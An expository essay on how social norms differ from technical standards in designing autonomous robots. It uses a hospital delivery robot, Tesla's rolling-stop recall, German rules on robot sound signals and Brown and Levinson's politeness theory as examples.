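# Social norms and technical standards in the design of autonomous robots

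## Social norms, social robots and the central question

A social norm is a rule of conduct that exists in a group because enough members follow it and expect one another to do so. Examples include queueing at a counter and keeping quiet in a library. Engineers who build robots for hospitals, shops and streets try to make them behave in line with such rules. The engineers also have to meet technical standards, which are published documents that set requirements for a product, process or test. A standards body issues them after a recognised procedure for reaching agreement. Philosophers have asked whether a machine built to behave politely follows a social norm or only behaves as though it did.

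A delivery robot carries medicines along a busy hospital corridor from the pharmacy to a ward. It must keep below a set speed, and it should not drive between two people who are talking. Somebody chose the speed limit and wrote it down, but nobody issued the rule about conversations. The staff go round people who are talking, and would think it rude of a colleague to barge through. A programmer can put both instructions into the robot's software, and a visitor who saw it slow down and steer round a conversation would probably say it was obeying two rules. How do the two rules differ, and does the robot follow either of them?

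Machines of this kind are already in use. Georgadarellis, Benjamin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration*, describe TUG, which delivers medication, and Moxi, which carries supplies, laboratory samples and drugs and had travelled 298 miles by the time one pilot study reported on it. After observing nurses for 53 hours at a large medical centre in New England, they concluded that robots are currently best suited to auxiliary and background jobs. Robots doing background jobs can still get in people's way. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in organizations*, had already used ethnographic fieldwork at a hospital with an autonomous delivery robot to study how workflow and surroundings affect how people interact with it.

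Research on robot navigation also gives the conversation rule some support. *SoGuDiff* (2026), a paper on steering robots by social conventions, cites earlier work reporting that pedestrians tend to avoid walking through groups. The review *Social Group Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) describes how people in conversation keep a shared inner space for the interaction, called the o-space. They stand in the p-space, and everything outside is r-space. A robot that drives between two people talking crosses their o-space.

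### What makes a rule a social norm

That people regularly walk round conversations does not yet show that a norm is at work, since they might do so for all sorts of reasons. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, therefore defines social norms by what people believe and prefer. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P consists of people who

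1. know that R exists and applies in S, and
2. prefer to conform to R in S, on condition that
   - (a) they believe that enough other people in P do conform, and
   - (b) they believe that enough people in P expect them to conform. For some people this is sufficient; others also need to believe that those people want them to conform and may reward or punish them.

The belief in (a) is an empirical expectation, a belief about what others in the group do. The belief in (b) is a normative expectation, a belief about what others in the group think one ought to do. A porter who sees nothing wrong with cutting through a conversation can still hold the normative expectation, because the porter knows the nurses think it is wrong.

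In the corridor, R is "go round people who are talking", S is any occasion when someone needs to get past a conversation, and P is the hospital's staff, patients and visitors. The porter satisfies the definition if the porter knows the rule and prefers to go round, given that colleagues do so and expect it. Bicchieri requires the preference to depend on both conditions, so a porter who came to believe that nobody else went round, or that nobody minded, would no longer want to go round.

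S must also be a mixed-motive game, a situation in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain from cooperation. The corridor plausibly qualifies. Suppose that a walker loses 1 unit by going round and a talker loses 3 when a conversation is interrupted. Two colleagues, each of whom sometimes walks and sometimes talks, then face a prisoner's dilemma. Each loses 1 if both go round and 3 if both cut through. If only one cuts through, that person loses nothing and the other loses 4. Each does better by cutting through whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both cut through than if both go round. The numbers are invented, but the trade-off has some support: *SoGuDiff* cites research in which robots that left groups intact caused less discomfort but were slightly less efficient.

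On Bicchieri's account, a norm changes this game by changing how people rank the outcomes. Someone who holds both expectations ranks them, from best to worst, as both going round, both cutting through, cutting through alone, and going round alone. The best reply is now to do whatever the colleague does, which is why such norms can be stable for years and then collapse quickly.

The definition does not require anyone to think about the norm. People mostly conform automatically, and Bicchieri treats the beliefs and preferences as dispositions that become apparent when something goes wrong, so a machine's failure to deliberate would not by itself disqualify it. The definition also does not require that anyone currently conforms. The Ik, a starving people whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull studied, had a norm of reciprocity, though hardly anyone was seen to act on it. They mended leaking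 roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) gives a simpler definition from within robotics. A norm is an instruction to do, or not to do, some action in some context, provided that enough members of a community follow it (prevalence) and demand that each other follow it (normative demand). In the corridor, the instruction is not to pass between people who are talking. It is a norm on the ward if most people there go round and would hold it against a colleague who did not. Context matters as well. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the norms that people named belonged to only one scene.

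The two definitions agree on ordinary cases but can differ on unusual ones. Suppose that, after months of short staffing, everyone on a ward has started to cut through conversations. For Malle and colleagues the norm has lapsed, because compliance is no longer prevalent. For Bicchieri it may survive, provided enough staff would go back to walking round if they thought others would. Malle's team also doesn't require mixed motives, so their definition covers more cases. Bicchieri classes rules of etiquette as conventions, because keeping them does not conflict with self-interest, and the corridor rule sounds like etiquette. By her test it is a social norm only where people are tempted to break it, as they presumably often are in a hospital with a late trolley and a narrow passage.

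A third account, by Brennan and three co-authors, leaves behaviour out of the definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) explains, they hold that a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members have attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know that this is so. On this view, norms make people accountable to one another. All of these accounts locate the norm in the attitudes of a group of people, so the choice between them makes only a limited difference for the robot, and nothing inside the machine could create the corridor norm.

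### What sanctions do

A sanction is any reaction, from a frown to a penalty, that punishes the breach of a norm. Sanctions give people who do not care about a norm a reason to keep it. They also make newcomers aware of the norm, as when a visitor walks between two surgeons and gets a cold look. Unlike some social scientists, Malle and colleagues leave sanctions out of their definition of a norm, because a community might keep a norm so reliably that nobody ever had to punish a breach, and it would still be a norm. Bicchieri makes sanctions optional. Some people conform out of fear or a wish to please, but others conform because they find the expectation reasonable, whether or not they would be punished.

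Some evidence supports their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often follow a norm even when they are anonymous and almost certain not to be caught. It also raises a theoretical difficulty, which is that punishing people takes effort. If only the threat of punishment made people follow norms, something would have to make the punishers punish, and something else would have to enforce that in turn.

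Sanctions can still be relevant to robots. Malle and colleagues suggest that an artificial agent could use the intensity of people's reactions as evidence of how strongly a community demands something. A frown would then give the robot information about the norm, even if it did not hurt the robot.

### Rules and regularities that are not social norms

Using Bicchieri's counterfactual, we can distinguish social norms from similar behaviours by considering whether a person would continue if others stopped, or stopped expecting it. Nearly everyone brushes their teeth, but this is a habit because each person has independent reasons and would continue alone. In an example from Malle and colleagues, coffee drinkers demand that others stand in line to order, but not that they take milk. Standing in line is therefore a norm, while taking milk is a widespread preference.

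Driving on the right is a convention. A driver keeps to it only because others do, so the preference is conditional, but once the others are on the right no sane driver is tempted to go left. Self-interest does the work that a normative expectation has to do in the corridor. (The definition by Malle and colleagues would probably admit the traffic rule as a norm, since drivers certainly demand it of each other.)

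The state lays down laws explicitly and attaches formal penalties to them, whereas social norms are often unspoken and nobody can say when they began, as Bicchieri (2014) observes in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*. The two can conflict. For example, a country may have a law against bribing officials even though everybody there does it. Moral norms, such as the norm against killing, differ from social norms in the excuses they allow. Bicchieri argues that "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a fair defence, but that "I killed the prisoners because the other soldiers did" is not. She concedes that the line between moral and social norms is open to debate. Philosophers such as Georg Henrik von Wright have also drawn finer classifications.

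Whether a pattern of behaviour is a social norm depends on how people relate to the rule, which the behaviour alone may not reveal. A relaxed Friday dress code in one office is a fashion, while a street gang's dress code is a norm enforced with penalties. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify norms from video of a corridor. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter as regularly as they walk round conversations, but only walking round conversations depends on what people expect of each other, and the video would not show that difference.

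### Social robots and two senses of "autonomous"

By one definition, a social robot is designed to give people the impression that it understands and responds to social behaviour, which excludes a plain delivery robot. Other definitions depend on how people treat the robot. *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* (Formosa, 2021) quotes the roboticist Cynthia Breazeal, for whom social robots are those that people anthropomorphise, or treat as if they had human qualities, in order to interact with them. Hospital transport robots can fit this second kind of definition. In *An automated box on wheels* (2021), Norwegian SciTech News reported on a study of 21 of them in a hospital. Roger Søraa, who led the study, found that people gave the robots social qualities although nobody had built them to be social. The label matters little for the corridor example, because a robot that drives between two people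 who are talking is a nuisance whether or not it counts as social.

Engineers and philosophers use the word "autonomous" for different things. The International Organization for Standardization's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines autonomy as the ability to carry out intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. Under this standard, a delivery machine that finds its own way to a hospital ward counts as a robot, but a remotely operated arm does not. Autonomy in this sense comes in degrees, which Formosa ties to how many kinds of input a machine can respond to, and in how wide a range of conditions, without a person directing it at the time.

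In philosophy, autonomy means self-rule. Theories differ, but Formosa finds that they typically require authenticity, meaning that a person acts on values that are really their own, and competence, which includes being able to reflect critically on those values and to adopt goals. The engineering definition requires neither. It refers to "intended tasks", and the intentions are those of whoever set the tasks. Kim, Anthis and Sebo, in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, remark that research in their field rarely treats autonomy as more than the degree to which a robot operates without human intervention.

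So the delivery robot's autonomy does not show that it can follow norms. Nor would a lack of full self-rule, which is autonomy in the philosophical sense, show that it cannot. People follow many norms that they neither chose nor endorse. Bicchieri gives the example of women who dislike wearing a veil but wear it because they believe that everyone expects it. If following a norm required full self-rule, much ordinary human politeness would not count as norm-following.

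Conformity is behaviour that matches a norm, whatever the cause, and norm following is conformity that happens because of the norm. Malle and colleagues make much the same distinction. They say that an agent shows "norm compliance" when it knows that a community follows an instruction and demands that it be followed, and tries to act on the instruction for that reason.

*Learning Social Cost Functions for Human-Aware Path Planning* (2024) presents an add-on for robot navigation, tested in simulation and in a real setting, that makes a robot respect queues and keep out of the space between people in conversation. The vision software used detected where people were standing but not whether they were talking. Two strangers waiting face to face for a lift would presumably get the same detour as two doctors discussing a patient, and the detour would stay the same if the whole hospital stopped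 caring about interruptions. The robot conforms to the corridor norm but does not follow it. It is harder to say whether a better machine could, and some philosophers argue that no machine could if its design fixes its conduct in advance.

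## What separates a social norm from a technical standard

Inside the delivery robot's software, the speed limit and the rule about conversations may look much alike, because each is an instruction that restricts how the machine can move. The difference lies outside the robot, in how each rule came about and what keeps it in force. The term "technical norm" can obscure this difference because writers use it for at least three things: advice on how to reach a goal, a published standard, and an instruction built into a device.

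### Three meanings of "technical norm"

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright used "technical norm" for advice about the means to an end. He also called such norms directives in *On Norms In General*, one of his Gifford Lectures, which became the opening chapter of *Norm and Action* (1963). His example was "If you want to make the hut habitable you ought to heat it." "Technical directive" is a clearer name, because nothing about the hut is technical in the modern sense and "technical norm" now has other uses.

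This directive rests on the factual claim that the hut will not be habitable unless someone heats it. Von Wright called such statements of necessary conditions "anankastic", from the Greek word for necessity. The claim is true or false whether or not anyone wants to live in the hut, but the directive presupposes that the person following it wants the hut to be habitable. Von Wright did not think the directive was simply the factual claim combined with the fact that the person has this aim. He returned to the problem in *Norms Language and Truth*, a later Gifford Lecture, with the example of someone who ought to break up a party now to catch a train, and conceded that the relation between the directive and the two facts was not clear to him.

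He also distinguished directives from conditional orders. "If the dog barks don't run" is an order for a particular situation. A parent who gives it probably has a good reason, since the dog may attack someone who runs, but could give it without one. The advice to heat the hut, however, presupposes that heating is necessary, so it no longer holds if the hut is already warm enough.

The hospital robot's speed limit could start out as a directive. Suppose, for illustration, that a person may step out of a doorway 1 metre ahead of the robot, that the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react, and that it brakes at 1 metre per second squared. From a speed of v metres per second, it needs 0.2v + v²/2 metres to stop, which is less than 1 metre only if v is below about 1.2. The reasoning then follows von Wright's structure. The robot cannot stop in time unless it stays below 1.2 metres per second, the engineer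 wants it to stop in time, and so the engineer ought to keep it below that speed. This conclusion does not need a committee's approval, and better brakes would raise the limit.

A published standard needs approval. The usual definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary of standardization whose 2004 edition ISO (2004) still lists as current. *Concepts, terms, definitions*, a page from the Croatian standards institute (HZN), gives the wording. A standard is a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for activities or their results, "for common and repeated use", and aims at the best degree of order in its context. A note adds that standards should rest on science, technology and experience, but this is not part of the definition, so a standard that rests on poor science is still a standard, though a bad one.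 An older definition from ISO (1976) did include that basis, along with public availability and the consensus or general approval of everyone with an interest in the matter.

A standard also does not bind anyone by itself. HZN separately defines a regulation, which contains binding legislative rules issued by an authority, and a technical regulation, which sets technical requirements directly or by referring to a standard. *Standard*, a glossary entry from the research-computing federation EGI, repeats the Guide 2 definition almost word for word and adds "Compliance is not compulsory." If a standard limits delivery robots to 1.2 metres per second, the hospital's supplier has to respect that limit only once a law, a contract or the hospital's purchasing terms require it.

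Other languages add to the confusion. The ordinary word for a published standard is *Norm* in German and *norme* in French. Germany's standards body is the Deutsches Institut für Normung (DIN), and France's is the Association française de normalisation (AFNOR). A German engineer who says that a robot meets the *Norm* probably means that it passed a test, and is not commenting on its social behavior.

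The phrase can also refer to an instruction inside a device. In *Sociology of Law as the Science of Norms* (2022), Håkan Hydén, a sociologist of law at Lund University, treats norms as expectations. He argues that these expectations now come less from people's dealings with one another than from systems people have built, especially the market and digital technology. He distinguishes two orders of normativity. The first is the algorithm as a technical instruction, and the second is its consequences for society when people use it. He calls the norms that arise in the second "algo norms". He compares this with criminal law, where knowing when a court should send someone to prison is different from knowing what imprisonment does to the prisoner, the victims and everyone else.

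In the corridor, a first-order instruction might be to stop whenever an obstacle is within half a metre. Suppose the nurses notice that a badly parked trolley can delay the medicines by ten minutes, and they start to leave the left-hand wall clear. Nobody at the manufacturer wrote a rule about trolleys, but Hydén still considers the new pattern an effect of the algorithm. In his view, a researcher can find such norms only by working backwards from the pattern.

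This use of "norm" is too broad to separate social norms from other regularities. If each nurse moves the trolley only because a blocked robot is annoying, the robot has led to a habit on the ward. The habit becomes a social norm when the nurses expect it of each other and show disapproval when someone leaves a trolley by the left-hand wall. Engineers could miss that a device can give rise to a social norm that nobody designed, and Hydén's distinction does draw attention to this.

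The same figure can therefore appear in three places. An engineer derives 1.2 metres per second from the braking distance, a committee prints it in a standard, and a programmer sets it as the maximum in the motor controller. Each could happen without the others. A committee might choose the number as a compromise between manufacturers, and a programmer might use it because it was the default.

### Customs as anonymous norms

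Directives, rules in a narrow sense, and prescriptions are the three main groups in von Wright's classification. Rules in the narrow sense, such as those of chess, determine which moves are correct and so define the game. Prescriptions include military orders and the laws of the state. Someone in authority issues a prescription to the people subject to it, makes it known to them, and attaches a threat of punishment. Von Wright added three minor groups that share features with more than one of the main ones: moral principles, customs, and ideal rules, which concern what somebody or something should be like, for example that a soldier should be brave.

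Customs are his nearest equivalent to social norms. He regarded them as social habits, which a community acquires over its history and imposes on its members. In Finland, he noted, people thank their hosts at the end of a meal. Others disapprove of a Finn who doesn't, but may excuse a foreigner. Unlike laws of nature, customs can be broken, and they exert what he called "normative pressure" to conform.

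In that respect customs resemble prescriptions, but nobody issues them. If there is any authority behind a custom, it is the community itself, including its dead members, so von Wright suggested calling customs anonymous norms. He also warned against becoming mystical about the community as a giver of norms. Nobody has to write customs down, and people learn them largely by imitation. In *Norms Language and Truth* he judged that customs probably depend on language less than any other norms do, and he left open whether animals without a language could have them. The punishment also differs, because a person who ignores custom becomes a stranger to the community rather than an outlaw, much like a child who stands aside while the others play.

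The rule about walking round conversations fits this description well. A new porter learns it by watching colleagues, and the hospital's management may never have thought about it. Published standards are harder to classify, and von Wright did not discuss them. A standards committee does not command anyone, although it looks like an authority. In practice a standard often works like a directive, such as "if you want to sell this robot as meeting the standard, you must round off its edges". Many of its clauses also resemble ideal rules, because they describe what a product should be like. Von Wright observed that people say cars, watches and hammers ought to have certain properties, and he declined to settle whether such statements express ideal rules or only claims about means and ends. A standard does not need to be a custom at any stage, and once a legislature makes it compulsory, its requirements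 become part of a prescription.

### Comparing the two

The table sets the corridor norm beside a speed limit in a published standard.

| | Social norm: go round people who are talking | Published standard: stay below a set speed |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The group, over time, with no identifiable author | A committee that reaches consensus and a recognised body that approves the text |
| What it needs in order to exist | Enough members with the right beliefs and preferences | A document that the body has approved and has not withdrawn |
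| Wording | None needed, and members may put it differently | A fixed text, often with defined terms and numbers |
| Exceptions | Members understand them from the situation | The text states them, or someone with authority grants them |
| Penalty for a breach | A frown, a remark, a loss of goodwill | None from the standard alone; lost sales, or legal action where a law or contract adopts it |
| Change | Expectations shift, slowly or all at once | The body revises or withdraws the document on a given date |
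| Means of checking | Find out what members do, believe and expect | Measure the product by a stated method |

The row on exceptions matters a good deal for robots. Nobody thinks a resuscitation team rude for running a bed through the middle of a conversation, and nobody has to authorise it. An exception to a written requirement needs formal approval, even when the reason for it is obvious. In *Mobile Robots on Sidewalks*, Thiel, Ziegenbein and colleagues describe two prototype delivery robots that they tested in the German town of Lauenburg. German law treats such robots as motor vehicles, which must have a seat for the operator. Everyone involved could presumably see that a small delivery robot doesn't need a seat, but its absence still went onto a list of deviations that required an exemption permit. The inspection company TÜV Nord judged the robots safe despite the deviations and proposed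 conditions for the permit, including a red flag on the robot and a companion with a reflective vest and a valid driving licence.

Those vehicle rules are a regulation rather than a voluntary standard, but the point about wording applies to both. A written text applies to anything its wording covers, including machines its drafters never imagined, whereas a social norm applies to a new case only once people form expectations about it.

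According to HZN, a technical specification should also state, where appropriate, a procedure for checking whether a product meets its requirements. Two laboratories that follow the procedure should reach the same verdict on the same robot. The corridor norm has no such procedure, and two nurses might disagree about whether a robot was rude to squeeze past people having a whispered conversation.

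### Whether either can exist when nobody obeys it

A standard can exist even if nobody obeys it, though it would be too simple to say that a social norm cannot. The Guide 2 definition gives "common and repeated use" as the purpose of the document, but a document can fail to achieve its purpose. If a body approves a standard for hospital robots and every manufacturer ignores it, the standard remains in the catalogue until the body withdraws it, even if everybody forgets about it.

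(Engineers also speak of de facto standards, designs that become dominant without a committee's approval. These do depend on use, and a de facto standard that everyone has abandoned no longer deserves the name. But they fall outside the Guide 2 definition, and in this respect they are closer to conventions.)

Whether a social norm can exist without being practised depends on the theory. For von Wright, customs are patterns of behaviour, so they exist only while people practise them. The definition by Malle and colleagues has the same consequence. Bicchieri's definition allows for unpractised norms, such as the norm of reciprocity among the Ik.

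The claim should therefore be that, on Bicchieri's account, a social norm can survive general disobedience but not general indifference, whereas a technical standard can survive both. The norm of going round a conversation no longer exists on the ward once nobody would follow it even if everyone else did and expected them to. The corrected claim also fits the other two accounts, because a wholly indifferent group would presumably have stopped following the rule and demanding it of each other.

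### Keeping to the right

Driving on one side of the road began as a convention in many places and is now also law. The German road traffic regulations (StVO), in the version published by Gewerbeaufsicht Baden-Württemberg, require drivers to use the right-hand carriageway where there are two and to keep as far right as possible. Von Wright calls this kind of rule a prescription and gives traffic rules as an example. It is not a technical standard, but it has an author, a text and a date, so we can use it to test the contrast between social norms and technical standards.

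In Germany, keeping right is both a convention among drivers and a law, and either could outlast the other. If the government repealed the law tonight, drivers would still keep right tomorrow because each would expect the others to do so. If every driver somehow came to drive on the left, the law would still require them to keep right, although obeying it would be reckless.

The law and the convention also cover slightly different cases. Under the StVO, a driver must keep right even when there is no oncoming traffic and the view is clear. The convention gives no reason to do so on an empty road, because there is nobody to coordinate with. The law also makes deliberate change possible. Sweden moved its traffic from the left to the right on a single day in September 1967, which no driver could have brought about by example. Even then, the new law worked only because drivers believed that the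 others would obey it.

### The rolling stop

Tesla's rolling-stop software followed a common driving habit that conflicts with a written rule. At an all-way stop, where every approaching vehicle has a stop sign, many American drivers slow to walking pace instead of stopping, and carry on if nobody is coming. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA on 27 January 2022, describes a function that made its cars do the same at up to 5.6 miles (9 kilometres) per hour. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles with the test version of the company's Full Self-Driving software.

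Tesla had set seven conditions, and the car came to a complete stop if any of them failed. The driver had to have switched the function on, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph. The software had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road entering the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

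The function had been in use since 20 October 2020. Claims Journal (2022) reported that drivers opted in by choosing an "Assertive" mode, and that the function appeared to violate state laws requiring a complete stop. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022, decided on 20 January to disable the function, and did so with an over-the-air update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, but its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, described the function as a defect related to vehicle safety.

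This defect was unusual because the software did exactly what Tesla had designed it to do. In its recall report, Tesla cited a higher risk of collision rather than a failure to meet any federal vehicle safety standard, and the relevant rule was state traffic law. The case therefore doesn't show a technical standard overriding a social norm.

Rolling through stop signs may not be a social norm. Drivers do it because it saves them a few seconds, and most would probably do it even if nobody else did, which makes it a widespread habit. It would be a norm only if drivers expected it of each other, for instance if they hooted at anyone who stopped completely at an empty junction. Some drivers may do that, but the frequency of rolling stops is not evidence of that expectation.

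The recall is more informative about what happens when engineers program an informal practice into a machine. A driver who rolls through a junction makes a rough judgement that it is empty enough, and a police officer who sees it may let it go. Tesla had to replace that judgement with written thresholds that a regulator could examine line by line. Leniency towards one driver on one occasion is also easier to defend than a decision made in advance to have tens of thousands of cars break the rule. The rule had stayed in force for years while drivers casually disobeyed it, and it prevailed after Tesla put the practice in writing.

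### A robot that may not say hello

In Germany, a written rule seems to forbid robots from being polite. Lena Fiedler, a researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, reports in AI Laws' *What's appropriate?!* that robots in traffic may use sound only for warnings. Speech therefore needs a special permit, and a robot on the street may not legally greet anyone. Fiedler doesn't name the statute, but it is very probably § 55 of the German vehicle licensing regulation (StVZO).

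Section 55 of the StVZO applies to robots indirectly. Thiel and colleagues explain that German law treats any land vehicle that runs under its own power and not on rails as a motor vehicle, with or without a driver. A robot that cannot exceed 6 kilometres per hour needs no registration, but it must still meet the StVZO's construction rules. They list § 55 among the rules that apply and summarise it as requiring at least one horn.

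*Straßenverkehrs-Zulassungs-Ordnung* (Regierungspräsidium Darmstadt, 2022) is more specific, requiring a motor vehicle to have a sound-signal device that alerts endangered road users to its approach. It permits horns that produce a sound of constant pitch. Under the fourth paragraph, motor vehicles may carry only the sound-signal devices that the section describes, plus sirens. A spoken "hello" varies in pitch and does not warn anyone, so a loudspeaker playing one could not qualify as a permissible horn.

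But § 55 does not mention speech or greetings. It restricts devices for sound signals, and a loudspeaker breaches it only if it counts as one. A car radio presumably doesn't, even when people outside can hear it. A loudspeaker that addresses passers-by more plausibly does, since it is meant to get their attention. Fiedler's claim is therefore a reasonable interpretation of the rule, though the section does not state it. Austria has a more explicit rule about use. Under JUSLINE's *§ 22 StVO 1960*, drivers may not give sound signals unless traffic safety requires it, and a driver whose horn is missing or broken must warn people by shouting instead.

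A German authority could permit a greeting, because the StVZO allows exemptions at the authorities' discretion. Delivery robots already depend on these exemptions. In its 2026 entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Gesetzliche Grundlage für den kommerziellen Einsatz von autonom fahrenden (Liefer)Robotern*, Starship Technologies complains that the StVZO still has no suitable category for its vehicles. They can run only for trials and for a limited time. The company has been running one such trial in Hamburg with the supermarket chain REWE since October 2025.

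§ 55 was written for horns, and its aim of warning people without frightening or bothering them is compatible with courtesy. It may ban greetings only because its wording is being applied to a machine its drafters had not considered. The social norm does not clearly cover robots. People who pass each other on a quiet path may expect a greeting from one another, but that does not mean they expect one from a wheeled robot, and some would rather not have it.

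§ 55 does not apply inside the hospital, because a corridor is not a public road, so the delivery robot may say "excuse me" as often as the staff find acceptable. If the robot crossed a public street to reach another building, § 55 would apply. It might also apply in the hospital's car park, since Thiel and colleagues note that public roads can legally include private land such as parking areas.

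### A difference in kind, and rules that are both

A social norm consists in the attitudes of a group, and on some accounts also in its conduct, whereas a technical standard exists because a recognised body has approved a document. Even a carefully written norm is not a standard until such a body approves it. Widespread compliance by firms does not by itself make a standard a social norm, since each firm may have its own commercial reasons for meeting it.

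Standards also depend on attitudes, but these are attitudes to the body that issues them and to its procedure. A body is "recognized" only because governments, firms and engineers recognize it, and if they all stopped, its publications would have no force. While they do recognize it, clause 5.3 of a particular standard can be in force even if nobody has any attitude to that clause. The corridor norm has no such institution behind it, so it depends on the staff's attitudes to the rule itself.

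A social norm and a technical standard can have the same content, just as keeping to the right can be both a convention and a law. Robot standards already exist, including ISO 13482 on safety and BS 8611 on ethical design, and a committee could write "go round people who are talking" into a standard for hospital robots. The rule would then be both a norm and a standard, and either could lapse without the other.

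Written rules also rely on social norms that they don't define. Under § 55, a horn may not exceed 105 decibels at a distance of 7 metres, measured on open ground, with no wind, at heights between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The same section requires that the sound not startle people in danger or bother others more than is unavoidable. It gives no way to measure this, so anyone applying the rule has to rely on a shared sense of what is startling or a nuisance. The opening section of the StVO is broader still and requires everyone in traffic to show mutual consideration. A robot manufacturer can check the decibel limit quickly, but to meet the other requirements it has to understand what people find startling, bothersome or considerate.

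A technical standard can also give rise to a social norm, as when engineers come to expect one another to meet a voluntary standard and think badly of a colleague who does not bother. They may hold to this norm even though its details are in a document that few of them have read in full.

If a committee adopts the corridor rule as a standard, it will need wording that a laboratory can test, perhaps that the robot must not pass between two people who stand facing each other less than 2 metres apart. This wording will not cover two nurses who are talking side by side while they look at a chart. If the staff later decide that slipping through with a quiet apology is fine, the norm will change within a month, but the robot will keep detouring until the committee revises the clause and somebody updates the software.

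## Politeness, and whether a machine can be polite

If the hospital's staff decide that the robot may pass between people who are talking as long as it apologizes, somebody has to choose the words. "Move" and "I'm sorry to disturb you, could I get past?" make the same request, but only the second is polite. The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out to explain such differences in *Politeness* (1987). *Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* (Kumar, Itzhak and colleagues, 2022) reports that most research on polite robots has used Brown and Levinson's theory.

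### Face and the weight of a request

Brown and Levinson took the idea of face from the sociologist Erving Goffman. Face is the self-image that a person wants to keep up in front of others, and it involves two wishes. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of, and negative face is the wish to be left free to act. An act that goes against either wish is a face-threatening act. Asking a surgeon to step aside threatens negative face because it interrupts the surgeon's work, while criticism threatens positive face. Wen and Williams (2022) point out in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality* that a public rebuke threatens both, since it makes people look bad and tries to control them.

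Brown and Levinson described five options, from the bluntest to the most cautious. For a robot stuck behind a surgeon, they might be:

1. Speak bluntly, or "bald on record": "Move aside."
2. Use positive politeness, which appeals to the wish to be liked: "Hi Dr Osei, help a busy teammate out and let me by?"
3. Use negative politeness, which respects the wish to be left alone: "I'm sorry to disturb you, could I get past?"
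4. Drop a hint, or go "off record": "This corridor is rather narrow."
5. Say nothing and wait.

A hint leaves the surgeon more freedom than any other spoken option, because it isn't an explicit request and the surgeon can ignore it.

The choice depends on the weight of the act, W, which Brown and Levinson gave as a sum:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how great an imposition the act is in their culture. The greater the total, the further down the list the speaker should go. Lumer and Buschmeier (2023), in *Should robots be polite?*, instead describe P as the speaker's power over the hearer. A programmer who used that definition in the sum would make the robot most deferential to the people with the least authority.

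Suppose each factor runs from 1 to 5. Suppose also that the robot speaks bluntly at a total of 3 or 4, uses positive politeness from 5 to 7, negative politeness from 8 to 10 and hints from 11 to 13, and keeps quiet above that. (Brown and Levinson set no such thresholds.) The surgeon barely knows the robot and has a lot of authority, but stepping aside is a small favour, so W = 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the robot should apologise and ask. A porter who loads the robot every morning is closer to being its colleague, so W = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and "Move aside" will do. If the lift is broken and the robot needs the porter to carry a box up two floors, R rises to 4 and the total to 6, so it should ask in a friendlier way, using positive politeness.

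Because the formula only adds, different situations can have the same weight. A visitor whom nobody on the ward knows might score 5 + 3 + 1, also 9, and would get the same apology as the surgeon. The formula is probably too simple. Lumer and Buschmeier cite studies in which power and distance affected politeness differently, and in which mood and gender changed their effects. Brown and Levinson themselves made an exception for emergencies, so it would not be rude to shout "Look out!" if a loaded trolley were rolling towards the surgeon.

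The formula also needs a value for the robot's own standing. Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, cite research in which people expected to have more power over a robot than over a person in the same role. If so, the porter's P might be 3 instead of 1. The total would then be 5, for which the theory's recommended style is friendly familiarity, which did badly in their own experiment.

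The formula leaves out onlookers. Wen and Williams include them in a simple model of rebukes, which multiplies the threat to face by how much the person being rebuked cares about each onlooker's opinion, then adds up the results to get the social cost. If the robot tells the surgeon off for blocking a fire door, with a threat of 2, in front of two students whose opinions matter 3 each, the students add 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12 to the social cost. Wen and Williams call the model naive, noting for example that ten extra onlookers probably matter more to someone who had two than to someone who had 102.

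### Is the theory universal?

Brown and Levinson subtitled their book *Some Universals in Language Usage* and drew mainly on English, Tamil and Tzeltal, a Mayan language spoken in Mexico. Critics objected that negative face reflects a Western idea of the individual as someone with a private territory to defend. In the late 1980s, Yoshiko Matsumoto and Sachiko Ide used Japanese as their main evidence. A Japanese speaker has to choose between plain and polite verb forms even to remark that today is Saturday, which imposes on nobody. Ide called this kind of politeness discernment, because the speaker recognises what the relationship requires and says it, without working out how to soften a threat. Yueguo Gu (1990) raised a related problem about Chinese, in which a host who presses an invitation on a reluctant guest is usually being warm, not intrusive.

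Defenders of the theory reply that only its framework is universal. Everyone has the two wishes and reasons about how to satisfy them, but cultures differ in what counts as an imposition and in how much distance and power matter. Fukada and Asato (2004) used this reply to explain Japanese honorifics. When a speaker addresses a superior, D and P are so high that the total is high enough to require deference even if R is almost zero. On the scale above, a remark about the weather to a senior surgeon might score 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, more than the earlier request to step aside.

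The reply preserves the formula but makes it harder to test. If a harmless remark can weigh more than a request, W no longer measures threat in any ordinary sense, and some choice of numbers will fit almost any use of honorifics.

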